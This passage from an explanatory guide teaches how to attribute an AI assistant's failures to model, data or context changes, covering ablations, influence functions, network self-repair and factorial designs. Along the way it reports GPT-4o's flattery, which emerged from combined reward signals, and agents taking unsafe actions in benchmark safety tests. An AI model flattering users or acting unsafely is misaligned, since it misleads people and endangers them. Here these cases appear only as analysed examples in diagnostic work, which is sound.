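Now that the clinic's engineers have chosen which failure to explain and which old versions to compare with the new ones, they have to carry out the removals. A removal is informative only if it is defined clearly enough that another engineer would build the same system, and if it changes nothing else. Removing the data, for example, shouldn't also change how the assistant retrieves records.

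### Swapping the model

For the clinic, removing the new base model means swapping it for the previous one. The failing assistant is the new base model fine-tuned on the new data, so to replace only the base model, the engineers have to fine-tune the old one on the new data, which produces a network that nobody has used before.

Reinstalling the assistant as it ran before the update would be quicker. But that assistant was the old base model fine-tuned on the old data, so the engineers would be reverting both the model and the data. With the new context, the old assistant fails 3% of the time, compared with 6% for the old model trained on the new data. The engineers would therefore attribute 37 percentage points of the failure rate to the model instead of 34.

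Other things often change when engineers swap the new model for the old one. The old model may need different fine-tuning settings or run on different servers, and someone may have worded the instructions to suit the new one. The engineers should keep these the same where they can and list any that differ.

### Removing data by retraining

Training spreads the effect of each example across the whole network, so nobody can simply delete an example from a finished model. The direct method is to retrain the model without it.

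Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested the effect of removing training text on a very small language model of 152 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Half of its training text came from the web and half was arithmetic in four formats. The test was 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in training. The researchers started from a model that could solve only a few of these problems and continued training it with different kinds of text removed. They removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks of text each time and repeated each version three times.

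| Text removed | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| random blocks | 148 |
| worked examples | 0 |
| single arithmetic facts | 126 |
| code traces | 139 |
| procedures in words | 144 |
| web text | 163 |

The random removal is an important control because it separates the effect of losing worked examples from the effect of losing the same amount of any text. The zero is still ambiguous, because the worked examples had the same format as the test. Without them, the model may have failed to learn the format, the arithmetic or both.

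Removing part of a data mixture raises the share of the rest, which makes the result for web text hard to interpret. Arithmetic made up 12,800 of the 25,600 blocks, or 50%. After the researchers deleted 3,200 blocks of web text, it made up 12,800 of 22,400, or 57.1%. The model solved 15 more problems than after random removal, but Lee and colleagues note that this may be only because it was seeing proportionally more arithmetic. Engineers can replace the deleted blocks with other text, but then the result also depends on the replacement.

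### Estimating the effect of data without retraining

Retraining a large model for every suspicious set of examples costs too much, so researchers have developed ways to estimate the result. *Influence functions* are the classic method. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, explain how they work:

1. Choose a quantity to track, f, such as the model's loss on the safe answer to a dosing question. The loss is lower when the model gives that answer a higher probability.
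2. Treat removal as a change of weight. Each of the N training examples has a weight of 1/N in the training objective, and removing example z lowers its weight to zero.
3. Calculate how the trained parameters would shift if the weight changed very slightly, and extend that shift in a straight line to full removal.
4. Calculate how f would change as the parameters shift, again assuming a straight line.

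The estimated change in f from removing z is then:

(1/N) ∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, which measures how that loss changes with each parameter, and ∇f is the gradient of f. H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the trained parameters. The calculation uses the trained model, so it requires no retraining.

For a group of examples, the usual practice is to add up the individual scores. Heo and colleagues point out that the scores add up only because of the straight-line approximation. Real retraining has no such property. If we allow f to curve, the estimated effect of removing examples a and b together is:

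effect of removing a + effect of removing b + κ(a, b)/N²

The extra term, κ(a, b), is positive when the two examples push the model in similar directions as measured by f. Suppose two nearly identical training examples teach the clinic's assistant to ask for a child's weight. Removing one does little, because the other still teaches the same thing. Removing both does more damage than the sum of the two separate removals, so examples within D can be entangled in the same way as the clinic's M, D and C.

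In tests on six combinations of dataset and small model, adding the interaction term brought the estimates substantially closer to the results of retraining. Simple sums can still help rank groups. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that the predicted effects of groups correlated surprisingly well with the actual effects, even when the predicted sizes were badly wrong, but showed that this correlation is not guaranteed. An investigator might use these sums to decide which group to test first, but shouldn't report them as percentage points of failure.

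A newer method, MAGIC, works through the model's actual training steps. Researchers test such methods by removing random subsets of the data, retraining, and checking whether the method correctly ranked the resulting changes in loss. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. *MAGIC* (2025) reports scores near 1 when 1% of the training data is removed, and lower scores at 20%. Earlier methods often scored below 0.4.

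When Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to a full training run of 30,518 steps, the numbers grew so large that 44.7% of the scores were unusable. After they capped the growth, the scores agreed with retraining little better than chance (0.17 to 0.22). Agreement was much higher, between 0.86 and 0.99, over windows of 100 steps in the larger model.

The rankings of individual blocks also failed to carry over to other runs. When the researchers changed the random seed, the batch size or the training algorithm, the correlation between the old and new rankings was at most 0.09. So an example may have caused a failure in one trained model without having the same effect in the next. The patterns for whole families of text did carry over, but a family's average score can be misleading. The worked examples had an average score close to zero because strongly helpful and strongly harmful blocks cancelled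 out, yet removing all the worked examples left the model unable to solve a single problem.

*Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) similarly warns against treating influence estimates as definitive evidence about individual examples. This matters if the clinic is considering blaming an answer that a particular nurse approved.

### Editing the context

Context is the easiest factor to remove. An engineer can delete a line from the instructions and rerun the test questions the same afternoon, as xAI did with Grok's old lines.

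A test that is easy to run can still miss the effect. The instruction that Anthropic added to its coding tool in April 2026 limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100. According to InfoQ (2026), weeks of internal testing before release showed no loss of quality. The 3% drop appeared only when Anthropic ran a broader set of ablations during the investigation. The instruction was the same in both cases, so anyone who reports "no effect" should always name the tests they ran.

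Edits can also create combinations that never occur in use. Suppose the clinic's new instructions tell the assistant to take the patient's age from the retrieved record. If the engineers delete the records but keep the instructions, the assistant will be told to use a record it doesn't have. It might invent an age or refuse every question. Either way, the engineers would be measuring the failure rate of a system that nurses will never use.

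That is a good reason to treat the instructions and records as one factor, C, and swap them together, although the test then can't separate their effects. If the clinic needs to know which of the two matters, the engineers can write instructions that work without records and use those as an additional baseline. The problem is worse for agents, because editing an early step can make the recorded later steps impossible.

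### When a removal sets something else off

The philosopher Elliott Sober imagined a particle that accelerates under both gravity and an electrical force. A third force would act on the particle only if the electrical force were absent. How much difference does the electrical force make?

Suppose gravity contributes 3 units of acceleration and the electrical force contributes 2, for a total of 5. The third force would also contribute 2. "What if the electrical force had been absent?" then has two readings:

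- **Let the consequences follow.** The third force acts, the total is still 5, and the electrical force made no difference.
- **Hold everything else as it was.** The third force stays inactive, the total falls to 3, and the electrical force made a difference of 2.

Someone planning to switch off the electrical force needs the answer to the first question, and someone who wants to know what the force did while it was on needs the answer to the second.

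The clinic could easily run into this. Say the engineers have written instructions that work without records, and the failure rate with those instructions is still 40%. They disconnect the records and the rate falls to 31%. They then find in the logs that the assistant has been searching the web for doses instead. When they also turn off web search, the rate falls to 14%. Disconnecting the records therefore lowers the failure rate by 9 points if the assistant searches the web instead, and by 26 points if it doesn't. The clinic should expect the 9-point drop if it disconnects the records and changes nothing else. The 26-point drop better describes how much the records contributed to failures in the original system, where the assistant wasn't using web search.

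Neither reading requires undoing what came before the removed factor. David Lewis argued in the essay reprinted with *Postscripts to "Causation"* that if an event had not happened, its cause would still have been there but would somehow have failed to produce it. So removing the clinic's approved answers doesn't mean removing the earlier model that wrote them.

An engineer who removes a factor can either keep what it has already affected or redo it. In OpenAI's goblin case, an engineer could remove the reward signal and then either keep the training data it had affected or generate that data again. Keeping the data would show only the reward's remaining direct effect, while generating it again would show the reward's total effect, including its effect through the data.

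### Self-repair in neural networks

Something like Sober's third force occurs inside language models. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to a running total. The model converts the final total into a score, called a *logit*, for every possible next word. Some layers are attention layers, which carry information from one word to another and consist of smaller units called heads. The others, called MLP layers, process each word position separately. Researchers often remove a layer or a head to find out what it does.

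In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They removed a layer by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt. They compared two quantities that match Sober's two readings. The *direct effect* is the change in the logit when the other layers stay as they were, and the *total effect* is the change when later layers are free to respond.

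The researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since damage to one layer should spread to others, but it was usually smaller. When they removed one attention layer, a later one often contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where the layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in how much the rest of the network compensated.

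McGrath and colleagues asked whether responsibility for the answer lies with the layer that produces it in the intact model or with the parts that compensate when that layer is removed. They left the question open.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) examined what happens when single heads are removed while a model processes ordinary text, including a million tokens (words or pieces of words) run through the model Pythia-1B. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many models, but it was usually incomplete and varied a lot from word to word. Sometimes removing a helpful head even improved the prediction.

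Much of this can happen without one part taking over another's job. Rushing and Nanda estimated that around 30% of a head's direct effect could be restored by normalisation, a step that rescales the running total before the model computes its logits. Removing a head tends to make the total smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. Another mechanism is *erasure*. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. If the head is removed, the later part no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

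They also warned that ablation can put a network into internal states that no real input would produce, especially when it replaces a head's output with zeros. The clinic's instructions without records pose the same problem.

Research in 2026 has made the effect easier to detect and has challenged the idea of a backup. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a well-studied task in the small model GPT-2. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads are largely responsible for supplying the name, yet removing all three changed the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Removing eight known backup heads as well caused 1.9 times the damage expected from adding the effects of removing each group alone.

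A backup that does nothing in the intact model looks like an irrelevant part if researchers test it alone. Gong and colleagues therefore measured each head's effect twice, once with the three main heads present and once with them removed, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

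Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that such parts already push against the signal, like a counterweight, and that removing the signal merely releases them. To test this, they weakened and reversed the signal in steps instead of deleting it. The contribution of a backup that switches on at some point should stay flat and then rise, while that of a counterweight should change in proportion to the signal.

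In four models answering true-or-false questions, 68 of the 81 internal directions tested changed reliably with the signal, and 52 of those pushed against it. Straight lines fitted to the results at three signal strengths also predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads that could be tested behaved like counterweights. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those cases. However, the researchers chose the directions for their link to words about truth, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Gong and colleagues' practical result still holds, since removing the main heads alone still hides most of what those heads do.

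Parts of a model often oppose each other even when nobody has removed anything. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer added. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this tendency can't explain its backup heads.

The amount of repair also depends on the model's size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six models trained on the same data in the same order. They removed heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits to the name task. The model with 410 million parameters compensated for the whole loss, but in the one with 12 billion, about 0.38 of it remained. An engineer who tests a removal on a small model may therefore underestimate its effect on a large one.

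These experiments show that a small change after removing a part is weak evidence that the part was doing little. They concern parts of one network on narrow tasks, so they don't show that training data and instructions compensate for each other in the same way.

### Three bugs and a workaround at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three bugs in the software that serves the models, which is part of the deployment context. (It gives both 25 and 26 August as the start of the third.)

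| Bug | Started | What happened | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| routing error | 5 August | some requests went to servers meant for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 |
| corrupted output | 25 August | unlikely tokens sometimes got a high probability, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 |
| faulty token selection | 25 or 26 August | the most probable token sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

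The routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent more short requests to the wrong ones, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16%. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. The traffic change would have been harmless by itself, but without it the routing error would probably have stayed small.

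Swapping the model would have misled an outside investigator. By 31 August the corrupted output no longer affected Opus 4.1, and the routing error had affected only Sonnet 4. A customer who switched from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.1 that day would have seen the problem disappear and might well have blamed Sonnet 4. But the switch would also have changed which servers handled the requests and which bugs affected them.

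The history of the token-selection bug goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that the model sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, the setting at which it should always choose that token. They added a workaround and later found that different parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable. In August 2025 the engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer necessary.

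The workaround had also hidden another bug. The software used a shortcut called approximate top-k to find the most probable tokens quickly. A fault in the compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions) sometimes made this shortcut return completely wrong results, and those errors reached users once the workaround was removed.

Testing one factor at a time would have been misleading both before and after August. Before August, while the workaround was in place, replacing the shortcut with an exact calculation would probably have changed nothing visible, so the shortcut would have looked safe. After August, undoing that month's code change would have made the errors disappear, so the new code would have looked like the cause. The new code explains why the errors began in August, but the older shortcut and the compiler bug behind it produced the wrong results. Anthropic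 rolled back the change and then switched to the exact calculation. It was also working with the compiler's developers to fix the bug.

The bug's behaviour depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but rolled the change back there as a precaution. The company's regular evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An evaluation that scores only the final answer can't detect errors the model corrects along the way.

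### Checks on a removal

The simplest precaution is to write down exactly what replaces the factor. "The previous base model, fine-tuned on the new data with the same settings" is specific enough for another engineer to build, while "without the new model" is too vague. Ahmad and colleagues show that the choice of replacement matters even for a small part of a network. Replacing its output with zeros, an average or the output from another prompt removes different amounts of the signal, so two laboratories can "remove" the same part and get different results. A second replacement is worth trying when it takes little extra work.

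The engineers should also check whether each removal changed anything else. In the clinic, they could compare the documents retrieved, the tools used, the servers that handled the requests and the make-up of the training set before and after. If something did change, they can hold it at its old value and run the test again, as they did when they turned off web search. Gong and colleagues did the equivalent in GPT-2. After removing the main heads, they held the heads their method had identified at their original outputs. The model's preference for the right name fell sharply, which confirmed that those heads had been compensating for the removal.

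Finally, investigators should put the factor back and check whether the failure returns. If it doesn't, some other change that coincided with the removal, such as a shift in traffic between servers, may have stopped it. An intermittent failure needs many runs both with and without the factor. Restoring data means training again, and one retrained model isn't enough because chance differences between training runs can look like an effect of the data.

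The engineers can also add the factor to the old system, which never had it. Because the clinic's factors interact, adding the factor can have a very different effect from removing it, even when both tests are run without error.

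## Test the factors in combination

So far the clinic's engineers have restored each factor on its own in the failing system. They could also start from the old system and add one new factor at a time, or restore the factors one after another, keeping each restored, until nothing new is left. With the clinic's numbers, these procedures give completely different explanations of the same failure.

### Adding, removing and removing in sequence

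Adding the new model, data and context to the old system one at a time raises the failure rate by 2, 1 and 1 points, which leaves 34 points of the 38-point increase unexplained. An engineer who runs only these tests will conclude that none of the changes matters much. Removing the changes one at a time lowers the rate by 34, 28 and 30 points, or 92 in total, so an engineer who relies on removals alone will conclude that each change is most of the problem.

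Removing the factors in sequence seems to solve this. The engineers restore one factor, leave it restored and go on to the next. Each step starts where the last one ended, so the drops always sum to 38. But their sizes depend on the order:

| Order of removal | Drop from M | Drop from D | Drop from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, D, C | 34 | 3 | 1 |
| M, C, D | 34 | 1 | 3 |
| D, M, C | 9 | 28 | 1 |
| D, C, M | 2 | 28 | 8 |
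| C, M, D | 7 | 1 | 30 |
| C, D, M | 2 | 6 | 30 |

The model accounts for 34 points if it goes first, 9 if it follows the data, and 2 if it goes last. Every row has the right total, so the total is no evidence that the split is right. Whichever factor goes first gets at least 28 of the 38 points. People tend to start with whatever is easiest to restore, which in the clinic is the context, so a team working in order of convenience would blame the instructions and records for 30 points. (Averaging over all six orders gives the Shapley value, which has assumptions of its own.)

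### All eight combinations

A *full factorial design* tests every combination of the factors. From all eight failure rates, the engineers can calculate how much of the rise appears only when certain factors are new at the same time.

They start with the single effects of 2, 1 and 1 points, and then take each pair. The new model and new data together raise the rate from 2% to 10%, which is 8 points. Their separate effects account for 3 of those, so the other 5 appear only when both are new. The same subtraction works for the other pairs, and whatever the singles and pairs leave over needs all three factors:

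| What has to be new | Arithmetic | Points |
|---|---|---|
| M | 4 − 2 | 2 |
| D | 3 − 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 − 2 | 1 |
| M and D | (10 − 2) − 2 − 1 | 5 |
| M and C | (12 − 2) − 2 − 1 | 7 |
| D and C | (6 − 2) − 1 − 1 | 2 |
| M, D and C | 38 − 4 − 14 | 20 |

So single effects make up 4 points of the rise, pairs make up 14, and the combination of all three makes up 20. This also explains the impossible total of 92. Restoring the old model removes every row that includes M, which is 2 + 5 + 7 + 20 = 34 points. Adding the three removals together counts the single effects once, the pairs twice and the three-way combination three times, which gives 4 + 28 + 60 = 92.

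Statistical software often uses "main effect" for a different quantity, a factor's average effect over all the states of the other factors. Adding the new model raises the failure rate by 2, 7, 9 or 34 points, depending on what else is new, and the average is 13. Two engineers with the same eight failure rates could report the model's effect as 2 points or 13, so they need to state which one they mean.

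The clinic can get the full table with little more work than the single removals took. The engineers already had the old and new assistants, and they trained the two mixed versions for the single removals. Running each of these four models with both contexts gives all eight combinations without more training.

### When single removals mislead completely

Suppose two other clinics changed only their data and context. In the first, the failure rates (%) are:

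| | Old context | New context |
|---|---|---|
| **Old data** | 2 | 2 |
| **New data** | 2 | 40 |

This is *joint necessity*. Perhaps the new data taught the assistant to answer without asking questions, and the new records leave out the patient's age, so a wrong dose requires both changes. Each factor looks fully responsible because restoring its old version cuts the rate by 38 points, yet it also looks harmless because adding it alone to the old system has no effect.

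In the second clinic the rates are:

| | Old context | New context |
|---|---|---|
| **Old data** | 2 | 40 |
| **New data** | 40 | 40 |

This is *overdetermination*. Perhaps the new data and the new instructions are each enough to make the assistant give the adult dose. Reverting only one of them changes nothing, so neither seems to be a cause. The first clinic can fix its problem by reverting whichever factor is easier to change, but the second has to revert both.

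The interaction is the rate with both new factors, minus the two rates with only one, plus the rate with neither. It is 40 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 38 points in the first clinic and 40 − 40 − 40 + 2 = −38 points in the second. A positive interaction means that the factors' combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means that it is smaller.

Real systems can produce results very close to those in the second table. In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents office tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and similar services. They switched two sets of instructions on and off: "skills", which explain how to use each service, and a "meta prompt" of ten rules about safety and thoroughness. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in an agent program called OpenClaw, completed 0% of the ordinary tasks with neither set, 58% with either one alone, and 56%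 with both. The interaction is −60 points. Someone who started with both sets and removed either one would have found no loss and might have called it useless. Li and colleagues think the remaining tasks were too hard for either set to help with.

The direction of an effect can change too. In Claude Code, another agent program, the same model took unsafe actions in this proportion of safety tests:

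| | No meta prompt | Meta prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **No skills** | 1% | 15% |
| **Skills** | 21% | 13% |

Removing the meta prompt from the complete system raises the rate from 13% to 21%, so its safety rules seem to protect users, but adding it to the bare agent raises the rate from 1% to 15%, which makes the same rules seem dangerous. The likely explanation is that a bare agent seldom works out how to use the services, so it can't do much damage with them. The interaction of about −22 percentage points held up in statistical tests, but the separate rates are imprecise (the 95% interval for the 21% runs from 9% to 35%), so the protective effect of 8 points is less certain.

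Li and colleagues ran all four combinations for only five of their eleven pairings of model and agent program, because the strongest models were expensive to run. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw only with neither set (0% success) and with both (63%), so the results don't show whether it needed both sets or whether one would have been enough.

### Adding or multiplying

The arithmetic so far assumes that effects which don't interact will add up. They could instead multiply, and then the same table can give a different answer. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, review how epidemiologists argued about this in the 1970s and 1980s. They use an illustrative table of lung cancer cases per 1,000 people over ten years:

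| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-smokers** | 1 | 5 |
| **Smokers** | 10 | 35 |

Asbestos alone adds 4 cases and smoking alone adds 9, so if the effects add, there should be 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 cases among people with both exposures. Asbestos alone multiplies the risk by 5 and smoking alone by 10, so if the effects multiply, there should be 50. The table shows 35, which is above the first prediction and below the second. An analyst who works with differences will therefore report that the exposures reinforce each other, while one who works with ratios will report that they partly offset each other.

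Schwartz (2006) describes this dispute over real data in *Modern Epidemiologic Approaches to Interaction*. A 1978 study by Brown and Harris found depression in 1% of people with neither stressful life events nor problems with intimacy, 3% of those with only intimacy problems, 10% of those with only stressful events, and 32% of those with both. Adding the two effects predicts 12% for people with both, so Brown and Harris reported an interaction. Tennant and Bebbington reanalysed the data by multiplying the effects, which predicts 30%, and found no support for an interaction. Schwartz points out that when both factors have an effect, there is always an interaction on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both.

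An analyst can choose a scale without noticing. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes such as a failed test run, assumes that effects multiply unless the analyst adds an interaction term. (Strictly, it multiplies odds, which are close to percentages when failures are rare.) For a failure investigation, percentage points are usually the better choice. Pearce and Greenland report the argument that decisions about public health depend on how many cases each combination of exposures causes, and the clinic similarly cares how many unsafe answers its staff receive. The clinic's factors interact on either scale. The new model doubles the old rate of 2%, and the new data and new context each multiply it by 1.5, so multiplying predicts 2 × 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9%, while the actual rate is 40%.

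Factors can interact even when a table of results shows no interaction. Pearce and Greenland imagine two people, one who falls ill after either exposure and another who falls ill only after both. Nobody is ill without exposure, half are ill with either one alone, and everyone is ill with both. The two effects add up, although the first person is a case of overdetermination and the second a case of joint necessity. The table would look the same if one exposure had harmed only the first person and the other only the second.

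Epidemiologists can seldom tell these situations apart because they can observe each person under only one combination of factors, but the clinic's engineers can ask every version of the assistant the same dosing question. They should keep the results for each question as well as the averages, since the assistant may fail two questions for different reasons.

### Ten factors

A full factorial needs eight configurations for three factors and 1,024 (2¹⁰) for ten. Removing ten factors one at a time needs only 11, including the original failing system. In *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, Baltes and Treude (2026) counted 185 settings in the documentation for Claude Code alone, which is far too many to test in every combination.

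A *fractional* design tests a planned subset of the possible combinations. Baltes and Treude plan to test 16 of the 32 possible combinations of five add-ons for a coding agent, chosen so that they can estimate each add-on's average effect and the interaction between each pair. This requires assuming that interactions among three or more add-ons are negligible. They support this assumption by citing an earlier study of configurable software, in which interactions between pairs were the most common kind.

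That assumption would fail badly in the clinic, where more than half of the rise needs all three factors. A half-size design for three factors also needs a stronger assumption, that pairs don't interact either. The engineers could split the table into two balanced halves:

| Half | Combinations tested (M D C) | Failure rates (%) | Estimated average effect of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 010, 001, 111 | 4, 3, 3, 40 | (4 + 40)/2 − (3 + 3)/2 = 19 |
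| B | 000, 110, 101, 011 | 2, 10, 12, 6 | (10 + 12)/2 − (2 + 6)/2 = 7 |

The true average is 13. Each half mixes the model's effect with the interaction between data and context, which raises the estimate in one half and lowers it in the other. Half B also doesn't include the system that failed.

Fractional designs may be better suited to developing a product than to investigating a failure. Developers usually test changes separately before release and drop the ones that do obvious harm. The failures that reach users are therefore more likely to require several changes in combination, and a fractional design relies on such interactions being negligible.

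Engineers can test fewer configurations by adding each factor alone to the old system and removing each alone from the failing one. For ten factors, that takes 22 configurations, including the old and failing systems. If a factor's two effects differ by more than chance would explain, it interacts with at least one other factor, and the engineers can then run a full factorial on the few factors that interact. In the clinic example, the model's two effects are 2 points and 34 points. This check can miss interactions that cancel out, but it would detect those in both of the two-factor examples above.

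### How many runs

The clinic's failure rates are exact by assumption, but real ones come from a limited number of runs. Suppose the engineers keep the new context and run each of the four combinations of model and data 200 times. If they happen to get the true rates, the interaction between model and data is:

40 − 12 − 6 + 3 = 25 points

(This is the 5 points for the pair plus the 20 that also need the new context.) Each rate p has a variance of p(1 − p)/200. The four variances add up, even though two of the rates are subtracted, so the 95% margin of error is:

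1.96 × √[(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.12 × 0.88 + 0.06 × 0.94 + 0.03 × 0.97)/200] ≈ 0.09

The result is 25 points, give or take 9. With the old context, the interaction between model and data is 5 points, give or take 6, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 200 runs.

The average effect of a factor is easier to measure than an interaction. With the new context, the new model adds 34 points if the data is new and 9 if the data is old, for an average of 21.5. This calculation uses the same four rates as the interaction but averages the two differences instead of subtracting one from the other, which halves the margin to about 4.6 points. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so the engineers would need four times as many runs, or 800 per combination, to estimate the interaction as precisely as the average effect. Pearce and Greenland note that typical studies in epidemiology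 are also too small to detect interactions reliably.

This calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. The engineers learn less about other questions from asking 20 questions ten times each than from asking 200 different ones. Li and colleagues allowed for this by treating each task, rather than each run, as the unit when calculating their intervals.

An agent's results can vary widely between runs of the same configuration. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on four scientific tasks under 432 configurations, with five runs of each configuration per task. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variation in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. If an engineer removes a factor and the agent then succeeds once, that success is very weak evidence that the factor caused the failure.

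### Crossing models with agent software

Much of the recent research on combinations of factors concerns AI agents. The software around an agent's model is called a *harness*. It supplies the tools, controls the model's input and determines when the agent stops, so it is part of the deployment context.

The evidence that model and harness interact is strong. Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026), in *Pairing Matters*, ran three models in six harnesses on the same 100 programming tasks. The failure rates (%) for two of the models and two of the harnesses were:

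| | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| **GLM-4.7-Flash** | 51 | 49 |
| **Qwen3-Coder-Next** | 43 | 78 |

Suppose a company moves from the top-left pairing to the bottom-right one and sees failures rise by 27 points. Restoring the old model would cut the rate by 29 points and restoring the old harness would cut it by 35, both more than the whole rise. Yet neither change would have done harm alone, since the other two pairings fail slightly less often than the original. This is very close to joint necessity, with an interaction of 37 points. Zhao and colleagues ran each task only once per pairing, so the margin of error on that interaction is about 19 points if we treat the runs as independent. The OpenCode harness depends less on the model, solving between 44 and 61 tasks with each of the three models.

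Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, used medical tasks, which makes their study closer to the clinic. They ran five models in five harnesses on 107 tasks, three times each, and divided the variation in scores into four parts:

- 58% came from differences between models.
- 12% came from differences between harnesses.
- 12% came from the interaction, meaning that some harnesses suited some models better than others.
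- 18% came from repeating the same pairing.

These percentages describe how much scores varied across the models and harnesses in the study. They aren't shares of blame for any one failure, and testing more similar models would probably have lowered the model's share. The split also varied by task. When agents had to find a fact in a long patient history, the harness and its interaction with the model accounted for 40% of the variation.

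Wang and colleagues also removed parts of a harness one at a time, with two models. Removing the planning tool lowered GPT-OSS-120B's average score on browser tasks from 0.18 to almost zero but didn't change Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's. Repeating an ablation on a second model is an easy way to look for an interaction between the model and the removed part, but it can't show whether two parts of the harness depend on each other. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) tested the removal of planning under only one default configuration, and notes that a full factorial experiment would be needed to find out whether the effect holds under others.

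*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that scores varied 5.2 times as much across models as across harnesses, and concludes that the choice of model matters more than the choice of harness. But the analysis behind that figure has no interaction term, so it gives each harness a single effect for all models. That average can hide large differences in how a harness performs with each model. In Zhao and colleagues' results, mini-SWE-agent beat SWE-agent by an average of 8 points across three models, but it was 35 points ahead with Qwen3-Coder-Next and 2 and 9 points behind with the other two.

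Averages can also hide opposite effects on safety. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on safety questions, both directly and through three kinds of agent software. One kind, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. On questions designed to tempt a model to agree with the user, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. Gringras warns that some of these changes may come from the test rather than the models' behaviour, because map-reduce usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split the questions.

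Extra time can also help one model and hurt another. In Wiedmann and colleagues' experiments, more agents finished when the time limit was longer, but the average score of those that finished rose only for the largest model and fell for the two smaller ones. The researchers suggest that a weaker agent may use the extra time to continue with a bad approach until it has something to submit.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that researchers should routinely test each model in each harness, then report the interaction between model and harness and how often changing the harness reverses the ranking of two models. According to Baltes and Treude, that paper's test of three models in three harnesses found a reversal in six of nine comparisons.

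Baltes and Treude examined 226 published experiments that compared harnesses and found that 35 never changed the harness by itself, which rules out even a simple comparison. Users have the same problem when a product gets worse. Ben Sghaier (2026) notes in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* that developers regularly blame the model when quality drops after a harness update. With the model held fixed, one harness's use of computation nearly doubled over 35 successive releases without a matching gain in quality. This rules out the model as the cause of the increase, but it doesn't show whether another model would have responded to the updates in the same way.

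### GPT-4o's flattery

Companies often test changes by adding each one alone, because they have to decide whether to approve it. Each of the changes behind GPT-4o's flattery had looked beneficial to OpenAI on its own. The clinic's separate tests would have been just as reassuring, with failure rates of only 4%, 3% and 3%.

A made-up example shows how such changes could together overcome the primary reward signal, which OpenAI said had kept flattery in check. Suppose that in training, the primary signal scores a flattering answer 3 points lower than a frank one. If a new signal favours flattery by 2 points, the frank answer still leads by 1. If a second new signal also favours flattery by 2 points, the flattering answer leads by 1, and the model learns to flatter. The scores add up, but the behaviour changes only when both new signals are present.

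To confirm an interaction, OpenAI would have to train models with different combinations of the changes. Testing every combination of the three changes it named would take eight models. OpenAI found that a user's stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly. Engineers could study the effect of memories without training more models, by giving one trained model the same questions with and without them.

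Testing factors in combination can still miss a failure if the evaluations don't measure it. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, so a full factorial experiment scored on them could also have missed the problem.

### Three changes to Claude Code

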